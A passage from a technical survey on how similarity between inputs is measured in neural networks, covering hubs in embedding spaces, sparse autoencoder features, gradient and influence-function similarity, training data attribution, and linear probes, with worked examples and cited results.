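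Distances between activations usually concentrate much less than distances between vectors with independent coordinates, because activation coordinates are correlated. The amount of concentration depends roughly on the activations' intrinsic dimension, which can be very low, as in the protein models that Valeriani and colleagues studied. Whitening would make concentration worse, because it gives directions with hardly any variance the same weight as the rest.

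A related problem is that a few inputs, called hubs, turn up among the neighbours of a great many others. For any dataset, the average squared distance from an input x to all inputs is

‖x − μ‖² + Tr(Σ)

where μ is the mean of the vectors and Tr(Σ) is their total variance. Inputs near the mean are therefore closer to the others on average. In two or three dimensions this makes little difference, because most inputs have neighbours right beside them. When all distances are nearly equal, a small advantage from being near the centre can put an input on thousands of lists. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) found that a small set of points took up more and more of the neighbour lists as the dimension rose, and that this did not depend on one particular distribution.

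Real image encoders have hubs too. *GICDM* (2026) examined the five nearest neighbours of ImageNet images in DINOv2's space, the least affected of the spaces it tested. The most frequent 1% of images appeared in these neighbour lists more than four times as often as the average image, and 10% appeared in none. Without hubs, one would expect a factor slightly above two and fewer than 1% of images missing from every list.

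These figures are low compared with layer 34 of ResNet152, where Doimo and colleagues found an image that appeared on more than 2,500 times as many neighbour lists as the average image. Dimension alone is unlikely to explain this. The hubs in that layer were mostly very simple pictures, so image content must have played a part.

Hubs are not always errors. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) found many hubs when it measured closeness by a language model's next-token probabilities, but these were common tokens and often reasonable guesses. Hubs are usually a nuisance in a search for similar inputs, and one remedy is a calibrated distance like the one Stein and colleagues used to search for copied images.

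### Sparse autoencoder features as new coordinates

Rescaling and whitening change the weights of a layer's directions without saying what those directions represent. A sparse autoencoder tries to replace them with coordinates that people can interpret. It is a small network, trained separately, that turns an activation vector x into a list of feature strengths f and then tries to rebuild x from them:

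f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per feature, and there are usually many more features than units in the layer. The function σ leaves only a few features above zero, for example by keeping the k largest values. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is one feature's direction in the layer. Training minimises the error ‖x − x̂‖², and some versions add a penalty for using many features.

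A sparse autoencoder has the same freedom of scale as a ReLU network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that the standard recipe removes this freedom by fixing the length of every decoder direction at 1. This convention makes feature strengths comparable across training runs, but it doesn't show how important a feature is to the model.

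*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) represents a whole text by each feature's highest strength over the text's tokens. For clustering, it records only whether each feature is present and compares texts by Jaccard similarity, with features in place of words. If one text has the features "dog", "apology" and "legal language" and another has "dog", "apology" and "cooking", they share two of the four features found in either text, so their similarity is 0.5. The shared features also show what the two texts have in common, which a cosine of 0.5 between activations would not.

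Feature similarity can differ from activation similarity even when the autoencoder rebuilds the activations perfectly. If dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, and we leave out the constant b_dec, the dot product of two rebuilt vectors is

Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ(x) fⱼ(y) (dᵢ · dⱼ)

A dot product between two texts' feature lists counts only the features active in both, even if other features have similar decoder directions. Suppose one text has only a "dog" feature and another has only a "puppy" feature, and the cosine between the two decoder directions is 0.9. The reconstructed activations also have a cosine of 0.9, but the dot product of the feature lists is 0. The comparison also ignores whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

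### What named features add

The main benefit of sparse features is that they let researchers choose which aspect of the texts to compare. Jiang and colleagues grouped 1,000 written solutions to school mathematics problems using an autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. They kept the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". The resulting groups reflected how the solutions were written. For example, one group used "first" and "then", while another connected steps with "so" and "since". An ordinary text embedding grouped the same solutions by subject, such as money or time, and so did one instructed to group by reasoning style.

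The groups based on features barely stood out in the ordinary embedding. Jiang and colleagues measured how much more tightly each group clustered there than a random sample, in standard deviations. The feature groups scored between 2 and 4, while the embedding's own groups scored between 16 and 46. The feature groups were also no more clearly defined than the embedding's. When a language model assigned solutions to groups from the descriptions alone, it matched 55% to 75% of each feature group, but more than 90% of two of the embedding's three groups.

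Named features are also useful for comparing datasets. Jiang and colleagues count the share of texts in each dataset that have a feature and look for the largest differences. They compared answers from Grok-4 and nine other models to the same 1,000 prompts, then had a language model check the proposed differences. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often, by 20 percentage points. Asking a language model to find the differences directly cost two to eight times as much and found smaller ones.

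They used the same method of counting features to find an oddity in the training data of Tulu 3, an open language model. Features for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a "hope" feature in the answers, which led them to mathematics answers containing the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then tested the model on new prompts and confirmed that it had learned to say this, even for some programming questions. This test makes the finding convincing because it measures the model's behaviour and doesn't rely on the feature labels.

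All of these comparisons used activations from Llama 3.3 70B, whichever model wrote the texts. For Grok-4's answers, the features are therefore an external embedding with interpretable coordinates, and they give no information about Grok-4's own activations.

*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to images. In one test, both datasets consist mostly of ordinary pictures of dogs, but about 5% of one shows dogs with surfboards and a similar share of the other shows dogs with motorcycles. The method compares how strongly each feature responds in the two datasets and reports the labels of those that differ most. Its descriptions had an average similarity of 0.548 to the correct answers, compared with 0.298 for VisDiff, a method based on captions. This similarity is a cosine between text embeddings, so it only roughly indicates how often the answers were right. Flora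 and colleagues warn that the method can miss any difference for which the autoencoder has no feature, and they add a second method to search for those differences.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are well suited to this kind of discovery. When researchers already know the concept they are looking for, simpler tools often do better. In one evaluation they cite, with 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on features did not outperform those trained on the original activations. A fixed list of features cannot add information to the layer's activations and may lose some, but it can suggest a difference that nobody thought to test.

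Feature labels can be wrong even when they are fluent. They usually come from a language model that has seen a few texts in which the feature is active. Naihin and Stambler asked one language model to describe features of Qwen3-8B and another to predict from each description where the feature would be active. Only about a fifth of the features passed this test.

Some features respond mainly to the length of a token's vector. The standard encoder uses a dot product, so a long vector can activate a feature even when its direction is a poor match. Naihin and Stambler trained a second autoencoder that relied mostly on cosine similarity. Features learned only by the standard autoencoder were active 22 times as often on the longest quarter of token vectors as on the shortest quarter. Two texts could share such a feature without sharing any content.

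With the new encoder, the best single feature's accuracy at recognising a given concept rose from 0.667 to 0.813, while reconstruction quality stayed the same. But the standard encoder did better on sentiment.

### Different dictionaries for the same layer

Paulo and Belrose tested whether separately trained autoencoders find the same features in a layer, as they should if the layer had one true list. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then matched one autoencoder's features to the other's so that the average cosine between partners was as high as possible, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7.

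Sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds on a layer of Pythia 160M shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 features. The shared fraction was only 30% for Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features. When nine seeds were used on the Pythia layer, about 35% of one autoencoder's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were hard to interpret, but some had clear meanings, so a single dictionary can lack features that people would find useful.

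The amount of disagreement depends on the method. Autoencoders that keep only the k largest features were less stable than older ones that use ReLU and a penalty. Earlier studies had reported over 90% agreement for small dictionaries of the older type. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

Dictionary size also changes which features a dictionary contains. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features for the same layer of GPT-2. In the larger dictionary, 657 features (43%) had no close match in the smaller one. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstruction, so it had been missing information.

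Other features in large dictionaries combine simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. This second autoencoder broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people and Germany, among others. The breakdowns were approximate and accounted for 55% of the variance in the directions.

An example from the same study shows how this can change which inputs are similar. Suppose a layer represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary may have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a larger one may have nine, one for each combination. The larger one needs only one active feature per object, which training for sparsity rewards.

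| Pair | Jaccard similarity with 6 features | Jaccard similarity with 9 features |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square and blue circle | 0.33 | 0 |
| Blue square and red circle | 0 | 0 |

With a dictionary of six features, a blue square is closer to a blue circle than to a red circle. If the dictionary has nine features, all objects that differ in colour or shape are equally dissimilar, even though the layer's activations are the same. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task.

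Two dictionaries could divide the same information into different features and still place the same texts together. Paulo and Belrose compared the directions of features, so their 30% is not an estimate of neighbourhood overlap. Measuring that overlap would require encoding the same texts with two dictionaries and comparing each text's neighbours. Jiang and colleagues caution that sparse autoencoders are not optimised for similarity, so anyone who ranks texts by shared features should run this check with a different seed and a different dictionary size.

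## Similarity defined by gradients, and its use in tracing training data

All the comparisons so far use what a network computes for an input. We can also compare inputs by how training on them would change the network. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021) defines two inputs as similar if changing the parameters to alter the network's output for one also alters its output for the other. Researchers use closely related scores to look for the training examples that influenced a model's answer.

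### A definition without a choice of layer

Charpiat and colleagues trained a network to align maps of buildings with satellite photographs, using maps that were themselves misaligned. Surprisingly, after three rounds of training the network and correcting the maps with its predictions, the median error fell from 18 pixels to 3.5. To explain this, they proposed that the network averages out the errors in the labels of similar inputs, so they needed to know how many training inputs it treated as similar.

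Comparing outputs doesn't show whether a network processes two inputs similarly, because two inputs can get the same output for different reasons. Comparing activations requires picking a layer, and that choice is arguably arbitrary. Combining several layers requires a weight for each, and those weights would be arbitrary too.

Their definition uses the gradient instead. For a network with a single output f(x), the gradient ∇f(x) is a vector with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which f(x) changes as that parameter increases. The smallest parameter change that raises f(x) by a small amount ε is

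ε ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

The same change alters the output for another input x′ by approximately ε times

∇f(x) · ∇f(x′) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

This score depends on which input comes first. If the two gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 2), raising the first output by 1 also raises the second by 1, but raising the second by 1 raises the first by only 0.2. Charpiat and colleagues therefore give two symmetric versions:

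- Inner product: ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)
- Normalised: ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′) / (‖∇f(x)‖ ‖∇f(x′)‖)

The normalised version is the cosine between the gradients, 0.45 in this example.

A network with two ReLU units shows how this differs from comparing outputs. Suppose it computes

f(x) = v₁ ReLU(w₁x₁) + v₂ ReLU(w₂x₂)

with all four weights equal to 1. For positive inputs, the output is x₁ + x₂ and the gradient with respect to (w₁, v₁, w₂, v₂) is (x₁, x₁, x₂, x₂). The inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1) both have an output of 3, but their gradient cosine is 0.8 because they rely on the two units to different degrees.

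In larger networks, the inner product includes the activations of every layer. If no parameter is used in more than one place, it equals

Σᵢ λᵢ(x, x′) aᵢ(x) aᵢ(x′)

where aᵢ(x) is an activation, or the constant 1 that multiplies a bias. The weight λᵢ is a sum over the units that receive aᵢ. Each unit adds the product of two numbers, which are how strongly the unit's total input affects the output for x and for x′. The weights therefore come from the network and depend on the pair of inputs, so nobody has to set them by hand.

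### What matching gradients guarantee

The main theorem is that two inputs with identical gradients have identical outputs, provided the last layer is a weighted sum, with or without a standard activation function applied to it. For a plain weighted sum, this holds because the derivative of the output with respect to each last-layer weight is the activation that weight multiplies. Identical gradients therefore require identical activations in the last hidden layer, which produce identical outputs.

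A cosine of exactly 1 is also enough if the output has a bias. The derivative with respect to that bias is 1 for every input, so two gradients with the same direction must also have the same length. A second theorem shows that, in a network without shared parameters, identical gradients mean that all activations that affect the output are identical.

These results are about exact matches. For a cosine slightly below 1, Charpiat and colleagues bound the difference between the outputs by a constant times √(1 − cosine), but the constant depends on the network. A cosine of 0.95 could therefore mean nearly equal outputs in one network and clearly different outputs in another.

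In a convolutional network, the gradient for each shared weight is a sum over positions, so two inputs can have matching gradients even if the same features appear in different places in each. Averaging over positions had a similar effect in ResNet152.

If a network has d outputs, each has its own gradient. The inner products between the gradients for x and those for x′ form a d-by-d matrix K(x, x′), and the normalised similarity becomes

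(1/d) Tr[K(x, x)^(−½) K(x, x′) K(x′, x′)^(−½)]

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, as before.

Evidence that the definition works well in practice is limited. In a test with a known answer, Charpiat and colleagues trained networks to predict sine waves of increasing frequency. The estimated number of similar inputs fell in proportion to 1/frequency, as expected when a network has to distinguish inputs more finely. For the satellite images, they estimated that averaging reduced the label errors to 2% of their original size, about as much as averaging 2,500 independent labels for the same input would. But they compared gradients with activations only through example pictures. For one residential area, the gradient neighbours were similar areas, while the activation neighbours made little sense.

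The method also takes a lot of memory and computation, since each input's vector has one entry for every parameter in the network. *Neural Random Projection* (2020) proposes a smaller substitute that needs only the activations from a forward pass.

### Loss gradients and influence functions

Most methods for tracing training data use the gradient of the loss, the error that training minimises, rather than the gradient of the output. The loss depends on the label y as well as the input. With a single output and a loss of ½(f(x) − y)², the product of two loss gradients is

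(f(x) − y)(f(x′) − y′) ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The loss-gradient product is the output-gradient product multiplied by both prediction errors. If either error is zero, the loss-gradient product is zero, however similar the inputs are. If the errors have opposite signs, similar inputs have a negative loss-gradient product, because training on one would make the prediction for the other worse.

Charpiat and colleagues object to using the gradient of the loss because, by the end of training on noisy labels, the remaining errors are mostly noise with random signs, so the similarity score would partly reflect mistakes in the labels. But someone who wants to know whether a training example helped or harmed a prediction needs those signs, and the label is part of what the network learned from.

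Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimate what would happen if one training example were removed. Let H be the Hessian of the training loss, the matrix of its second derivatives. If the parameters are at a minimum and there are N training examples, removing example i moves the minimum by about (1/N) H⁻¹gᵢ, where gᵢ is that example's loss gradient. The loss on a test example with gradient g then changes by about

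(1/N) gᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

A positive value means that removing the example would increase the test loss, so the example was helpful.

The inverse Hessian reduces the effect of parameter changes that would greatly increase the loss on the other training examples. Suppose the second derivatives of the loss are 100 for one parameter and 1 for another, with no interaction between them, and the test gradient is (1, 1). Its dot product is 3 with a training gradient of (3, 0) and 1 with a training gradient of (0, 1). With the inverse Hessian, these values become 0.03 and 1, so the second example ranks first.

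### Rescaling changes plain gradient products

Gradient similarity does not require choosing a layer, but it still depends on the scale of the units, which can change without changing the network's function. In the two-unit network, multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing v₁ by 10 leaves every output unchanged. The gradient for positive inputs changes from (x₁, x₁, x₂, x₂) to (0.1x₁, 10x₁, x₂, x₂), so x₁ has far more influence on the similarity. For the input A = (1, 2), this reverses which of two other inputs is more similar to it.

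| Input | Gradient cosine with A, original | After rescaling the first unit |
|---|---|---|
| B = (1, 1) | 0.949 | **0.991** |
| C = (1, 4) | **0.976** | 0.972 |

Gradient similarity also counts units that the network doesn't currently use. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its activation has no effect on the output, but the output's derivative with respect to that weight equals the activation. Counting the unit is reasonable for predicting how the network will learn, since training could start using it, but misleading for explaining the network's current answers.

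The product with the exact inverse Hessian doesn't have the scale problem. Rescaling multiplies the parameters by a diagonal matrix S, which changes each gradient g to S⁻¹g and the Hessian to S⁻¹HS⁻¹. The factors cancel:

(S⁻¹g)ᵀ (S⁻¹HS⁻¹)⁻¹ (S⁻¹g′) = gᵀH⁻¹g′

For example, if a model has one parameter, rescaling it so that its value is 10 times as large divides each gradient by 10. The product of two gradients and the second derivative are both divided by 100, so their ratio is unchanged.

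The Hessian's exact inverse is hard to obtain. In a ReLU network trained without weight decay, the Hessian at a minimum has no inverse, because the loss is flat along the direction that rescales a unit. Implementations usually add a constant to the Hessian's diagonal, which makes the score depend on scale again. Charpiat and colleagues mention another remedy, natural gradients, which use the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how much parameter changes alter the network's predicted probabilities.

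### The last layer's gradient contains the label

For a classifier's last layer, the loss gradient has a simple form. Let h be the vector of activations in the last hidden layer and W the weight matrix that turns h into one score per class. The softmax function converts the scores Wh into probabilities p. Let e be the error vector, which is p minus a vector with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others.

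With the usual cross-entropy loss, −ln p_y, the derivative with respect to the weight linking activation hⱼ to class c is e_c hⱼ. The product of two examples' gradients is therefore

Σ_c Σⱼ (e_c hⱼ)(e′_c h′ⱼ) = (h · h′)(e · e′)

and the gradient cosine is cos(h, h′) × cos(e, e′). If the classes have biases, h gets an extra entry that is always 1.

Suppose a network gives a test photograph probabilities of 0.80 for cat, 0.15 for dog and 0.05 for truck. We don't know its true label, so we use the predicted one, cat, which gives the error vector (−0.20, 0.15, 0.05). The table compares the photograph with three training images, using made-up activation cosines.

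| Training image | Probabilities (cat, dog, truck) | Error vector | Activation cosine | Error cosine | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.60 | 1.00 | **0.60** |
| Dog | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | (0.3, −0.4, 0.1) | **0.95** | −0.88 | −0.84 |
| Truck | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | (0.1, 0.1, −0.2) | 0.20 | −0.24 | −0.05 |

The dog has by far the most similar activations, but the cat has the highest gradient cosine. An error vector is negative only in the entry for the labelled class, so the cosine between the error vectors of two examples with the same label is never negative. It is usually negative for examples with different labels, but not when the network assigns both a high probability of the same third class, such as when it classifies both a cat and a dog as trucks.

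The formula also gives the gradient's length, ‖h‖ × ‖e‖, which affects dot products but not cosines. In a two-class problem, the error vector is 99 times as long for a training example whose label has a probability of 0.01 as for one whose label has a probability of 0.99. A dot product therefore favours training examples that the network gets badly wrong, such as outliers and labelling mistakes.

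### Three tests of similar training examples

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, compared these spaces as ways to explain a prediction by showing a similar training example. They used six datasets of images, text and tables, and 13 models, of which seven were neural networks and six were logistic regressions, which have no hidden layers. They applied three tests:

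- Model randomisation: the ranking of training examples should change when random parameters replace the trained ones.
- Same class: the most similar training example should have the label that the model predicts for the test input.
- Same subclass: after merging the original classes at random into two and training a model to distinguish those two, the most similar training example should come from the test input's original class.

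The subclass test might group cats and lorries as class A, and frogs and aeroplanes as class B. Showing a lorry to explain why a cat is in class A would pass the class test but fail the subclass test. The table gives the average success rates, and a "pass" on the randomisation test is Hanawa and colleagues' judgement.

| Space and distance rule | Randomisation | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
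| Raw input, Euclidean | Fail | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Last hidden layer, Euclidean | Pass | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Last hidden layer, cosine | Pass | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| All hidden layers, cosine | Fail | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Loss gradient, dot product | Pass | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Loss gradient, cosine | Pass | **0.996** | **0.753** |
| Influence function | Pass | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Influence function, cosine version | Pass | 0.779 | 0.659 |

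The last hidden layer's scores matter most for choosing a space. Nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance in that layer shared the predicted class 88% of the time but the original subclass only 63% of the time, no better than the 64% for raw inputs. Training had brought members of each class closer together but had not preserved the similarities within the class.

The effect was extreme in MobileNetV2, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The last hidden layer scored 1.00 on the class test but only 0.29 on the subclass test, where raw pixels scored 0.26. If five original classes were merged into each new one, choosing at random within the correct new class would score 0.20. The cosine over all hidden layers scored 0.71 on the subclass test, so earlier layers still distinguished the subclasses. Searching for similar training examples with the last layer is therefore likely to return examples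 that share the input's label but have little else in common with it.

Dot products did badly because they grow with the length of the gradients. Hanawa and colleagues found that a few training examples with very long gradients were rated the most similar to many different test inputs, whatever their class. Switching to cosine largely fixed this. For gradients weighted by the inverse Fisher matrix, the switch raised the average class score from 0.23 to 0.96 and the subclass score from 0.18 to 0.71. In principle, the Fisher-weighted cosine also stays the same when units are rescaled, unlike the plain gradient cosine.

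The results of the randomisation test are less clear than the table suggests. The all-layer cosine failed because its rankings for the trained and random networks had a correlation of 0.78 on MNIST and 0.77 on Segment, a tabular dataset of image measurements. The last hidden layer passed despite a correlation of about 0.6 on Segment. On MobileNetV2, where the all-layer cosine did best on subclasses, its correlation was only 0.02, so it would have passed easily on that network alone.

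### How much the class test favours gradients

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the gradient cosine because it was the only measure to do well on all three tests. However, the class test checks whether the training example's label matches the predicted one, and the gradients are computed using both labels, which mostly explains the near-perfect score. Activations and raw inputs don't directly include the training label.

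A logistic regression on CIFAR-10 classified only 35% of images correctly, yet its gradient cosine scored 1.00 on the class test, compared with 0.26 for the raw-pixel cosine. The model has no hidden layers, so h is the input and, apart from the effect of the biases, the gradient cosine is the raw-input cosine multiplied by the error cosine. The rise from 0.26 to 1.00 therefore comes from the labels in the error vectors. Picking any training image with the predicted label would also score 1.00, without comparing the images.

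The subclass test is fairer, but the label still helps. With two classes, every error vector points in the direction (−1, 1) or (1, −1), depending on the label. The error cosine is therefore 1 for two examples with the same label and −1 for two with different labels, so it cannot distinguish subclasses. Hanawa and colleagues found that the error cosine alone performed at about chance level on this test.

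It can still remove every candidate with the wrong label. In the six logistic regressions, raw-input cosine averaged 0.70 on the subclass test and gradient cosine averaged 0.79. Again apart from the biases, gradient cosine ranks the examples with the right label by their raw-input cosine, so the improvement comes from removing those with the wrong label.

Part of the gradient cosine's lead also comes from which models the averages include. The scores for raw inputs and the gradient cosine cover all 13 models, while those for hidden layers can cover only the seven networks. On those seven, the all-layer cosine has a subclass score of 0.74, ahead of the gradient cosine at 0.72. With Euclidean distance, the last hidden layer scores 0.63 and raw input 0.61.

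A better comparison would search each space only among training examples with the predicted label. Every method would then get a perfect class score, and the subclass scores would measure how much each space adds beyond the label. The comparison could also include the output gradients that Charpiat and colleagues proposed. Hanawa and colleagues credit them with the gradient cosine but compute it from the loss, the version Charpiat and colleagues objected to, so these results don't test the original definition.

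### Matching activations can lead to different updates

The last layer's gradient depends on the error as well as the activations, so two tasks can have identical activations and still change the network in unrelated ways. *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) proves this for tasks that share an encoder and an output layer.

Suppose one task classifies photographs as cat or dog and the other as day or night. The output layer has four classes, and each task uses only its own two. A given photograph produces the same activations h in both tasks, but the error vectors might be (−0.3, 0.3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −0.4, 0.4). Their dot product is zero, so the gradients are at right angles. Training the output layer on one task would not move its weights along the other task's gradient.

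Sweeney compares whole tasks by their Fisher matrices, which here are averages of ggᵀ over a task's examples, where g is an example's gradient. Fisher alignment is the cosine between two such matrices, treated as long vectors. For the output layer, the unnormalised version is

E[(h · h′)² (e · e′)²]

where E is the average over one example from each task. It is zero for the two photograph tasks, although any measure that uses only activations would treat them as identical. It follows that no formula can recover Fisher alignment from CKA, the measure that compares pairwise dot products in two spaces.

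The proof covers only the output layer and uses tasks with no labels in common. It doesn't show that two separately trained networks with matching activations must learn differently. An experiment with Llama-3.1-8B shows that the problem can also arise when tasks share a vocabulary. Sweeney ended every prompt in three question datasets with "The answer is" and changed only the pair of answer words (such as yes and no, or true and false), so a causal model's activations before the answer are identical in all versions.

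The aim was to predict which of five other versions would be best to fine-tune on before testing on a given version. Predictions based on activations were right 20% of the time, which is chance. Those based on Fisher alignment were right 66.7% of the time, and those based on the similarity of the errors alone were right 72.2% of the time. There were only 54 choices, so the last two methods differ by three correct predictions.

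Activations did much better when the inputs differed. Across 100 text domains with 24 candidates each, comparing them identified the best source 46.3% of the time, compared with 45.7% for Fisher alignment and 4.2% for guessing. Comparing activations may therefore be enough for choosing training data in ordinary cases, but it fails when tasks have similar inputs and differ in their answers.

### Twelve ways to trace a language model's training data

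Training data attribution gives each training document a score for its contribution to a model's output. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, tested whether methods based on different spaces give similar scores. They compared 12:

| Group | Methods |
|---|---|
| Gradients | Raw loss gradients, gradients scaled to length 1, gradients adjusted as in the Adam training algorithm, gradients adjusted by an approximate inverse Hessian |
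| The model's own activity | Last token's activations in the final layer, average of the tokens' activations in the final layer, a summary of attention patterns |
| External embeddings | Two text embedding models with 8 billion parameters each |
| Word overlap | BM25, Jaccard similarity, TF-IDF |

The experiments used seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on five datasets: general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension, and a benchmark for tracing facts. LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed, kept the gradients practical to compute. The comparison of methods used 1,000 documents for each combination of model and dataset.

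Methods in the same group usually arranged the documents similarly, while those in different groups did not. Rankings from gradients had a negligible correlation with rankings from embeddings. The grouping was much the same across models and datasets.

BM25 and the attention summary were an exception, with fairly similar arrangements even though they ranked documents differently. Both may depend on document length, but Schoenegger and Roth didn't test this.

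They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only when both methods were in the same group. For methods in different groups, it exceeded 0.65 only between word-overlap and embedding methods.

Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods can disagree on the full ranking but agree on the relative importance of individual documents, which might explain why quite different methods do equally well on some practical tasks. Their prediction test doesn't establish this, because for each test document it fits a single weight to the difference between two scores, so it can essentially only keep the first method's order or reverse it. Under this test, a method that ranked every document in the opposite order would be perfectly predictable.

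Kendall's rank correlation, which the paper also reports, already measures agreement on pairs. An accuracy of 0.65 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 or −0.3. If accuracy is high while the average correlation is near zero, the order is probably reversed for some test documents and kept for others. Anyone who wants to replace a method with one that takes less compute would need to know whether the order is kept or reversed for each document.

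The closest documents under each method show what the scores respond to. Schoenegger and Roth inspected 60 comparisons by hand, using one method from each group:

- BM25 often matched repeated wording in the prompt templates.
- In the mathematics data, the embedding model tended to match the descriptions of the imaginary people for whom the problems were written.
- In one mathematics case, the gradient neighbours broke the problem into steps, as the test document did, while the neighbours by final-layer activations did not.
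- Gradients, activations and embeddings sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with answers about the model's knowledge cutoff, although the topics were unrelated.

These are all similarities, but in different respects, as we would expect from Goodman's argument. A search for training documents on the same subject and a search for documents that taught the same behaviour can both be reasonable and return different results.

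Both activation vectors came from the final layer, which is often a poor choice for comparing texts in ordinary language models, so a different layer might give better results. The gradients covered only the LoRA parameters, and gradients for the full model might produce different rankings. These limitations make it risky to assume exactly the same level of agreement in other models, but neither explains why embeddings and gradients disagree so strongly.

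### Similar inputs and causes of an output

Which method is right depends on whether we want training examples that the model represents similarly to the input or examples that caused its output, so we can't choose between the methods from their low agreement alone. An example can meet either criterion without meeting the other.

Suppose a training set contains two identical copies of a document, and a test input has the same text. Both copies are as close as possible to the test input, but removing either one may change almost nothing because the other remains. Removing both could change the model's answer completely. Ranking individual documents by similarity would therefore put both copies at the top, even if they would be near the bottom when ranked by the effect of removing one.

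If a sentence appears in the training data once with a positive label and once with a negative label, the two examples have identical activations, but in a two-class model their loss gradients point in exactly opposite directions. One example supports a positive prediction for a similar sentence, and the other opposes it. A search by activations would return both but wouldn't show which one supported the prediction.

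Gradient similarity can also miss training examples that the model learned from. By the end of training, an example that the model has learned perfectly has almost no error, so its gradient is close to zero. Its dot product with any test gradient will be tiny, even if the model learned the answer from that example. To address this, some methods add up the dot products from several points in training, when the error was still large. Normalising the final gradient gives it unit length but doesn't show how much the example contributed.

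The difference between similarity and causation matters when someone uses retrieved examples to correct a model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents a language model designed to trace its outputs to training data, and describes retrieving similar training data as a step in diagnosing and correcting the model's behaviour. Similar examples can suggest what the model may have learned from, but showing that they caused the behaviour requires changing the training data and checking whether the behaviour changes.

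Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain their models without the highest-ranked documents, so their study can't show which methods find causes. A useful follow-up would retrain a small model without the documents each method ranks highest, using the controls that Yadav and Chaudhuri's experiment lacked. Removing whole groups of near-duplicates would keep the remaining copies from hiding an effect.

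## What probes find that distances miss

A distance adds up all the differences between two vectors, whether they hold activations or gradients. Two inputs can therefore be close even if they differ in a property that the network's answer depends on, as long as that property contributes little to the total. A probe reads one chosen property and disregards the rest, so it can find information that hardly affects distances.

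### Reading one property from a layer

A linear probe is a classifier with a single layer of weights. To train one, researchers run labelled inputs through a network, record the activation vector h for each, and fit a matrix A and a vector b so that softmax(Ah + b) gives the correct label a high probability. The network's parameters stay fixed. For a numeric property, such as year of birth, the probe predicts w · h + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is now a single number.

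A layer can contain information that a linear probe cannot read. For example, four input bits determine whether an odd number of them are 1, but no weighted sum of the bits separates the odd cases from the even ones. Once a layer has computed the answer, a linear probe can read it.

Being readable is also different from being large in the layer's distances, as in the earlier example of the open and closed pizza boxes.

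### Variance as a share of distance

The size of a property's effect on distances has an exact measure. Let h and h′ be the vectors of two inputs drawn independently at random, and let μ be the mean vector. The average squared distance between them is

E‖h − h′‖² = E‖h − μ‖² + E‖h′ − μ‖² − 2E[(h − μ) · (h′ − μ)]

Each of the first two terms equals the total variance V, the sum of the variances of all the units. The last term is zero because the inputs are independent, so the average squared distance is 2V.

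If we replace each input's vector with the average vector of all inputs that share its value of some feature, the variance of the new vectors is the part of V that the feature explains. By the same calculation, the average squared distance between the new vectors is twice that variance. A feature that explains 5% of the variance therefore accounts for 5% of the average squared distance.

The table shows this for a feature with two equally common values when V = 1, which makes the average over all pairs 2.

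| Variance explained | Average squared distance, same value | Average squared distance, different values |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 2.1 |

A linear probe could be perfectly accurate in both cases, because it needs only a direction along which the two values don't overlap, however much the inputs vary in other directions.

### An easy feature and a hard one

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two unrelated features of 32 input bits. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks had a separate output for each feature and computed both perfectly on new inputs.

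Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one only about 5%. The network used both features in the same way after that layer, since each output was a weighted sum of the layer's activations.

The hard feature had a substantial effect on the output despite its small share. In the 2024 study, shifting the activations along the hard feature's direction reversed the network's answer about that feature for every test input, without changing its answer about the easy one. Reversing the answer about the easy feature took a larger shift.

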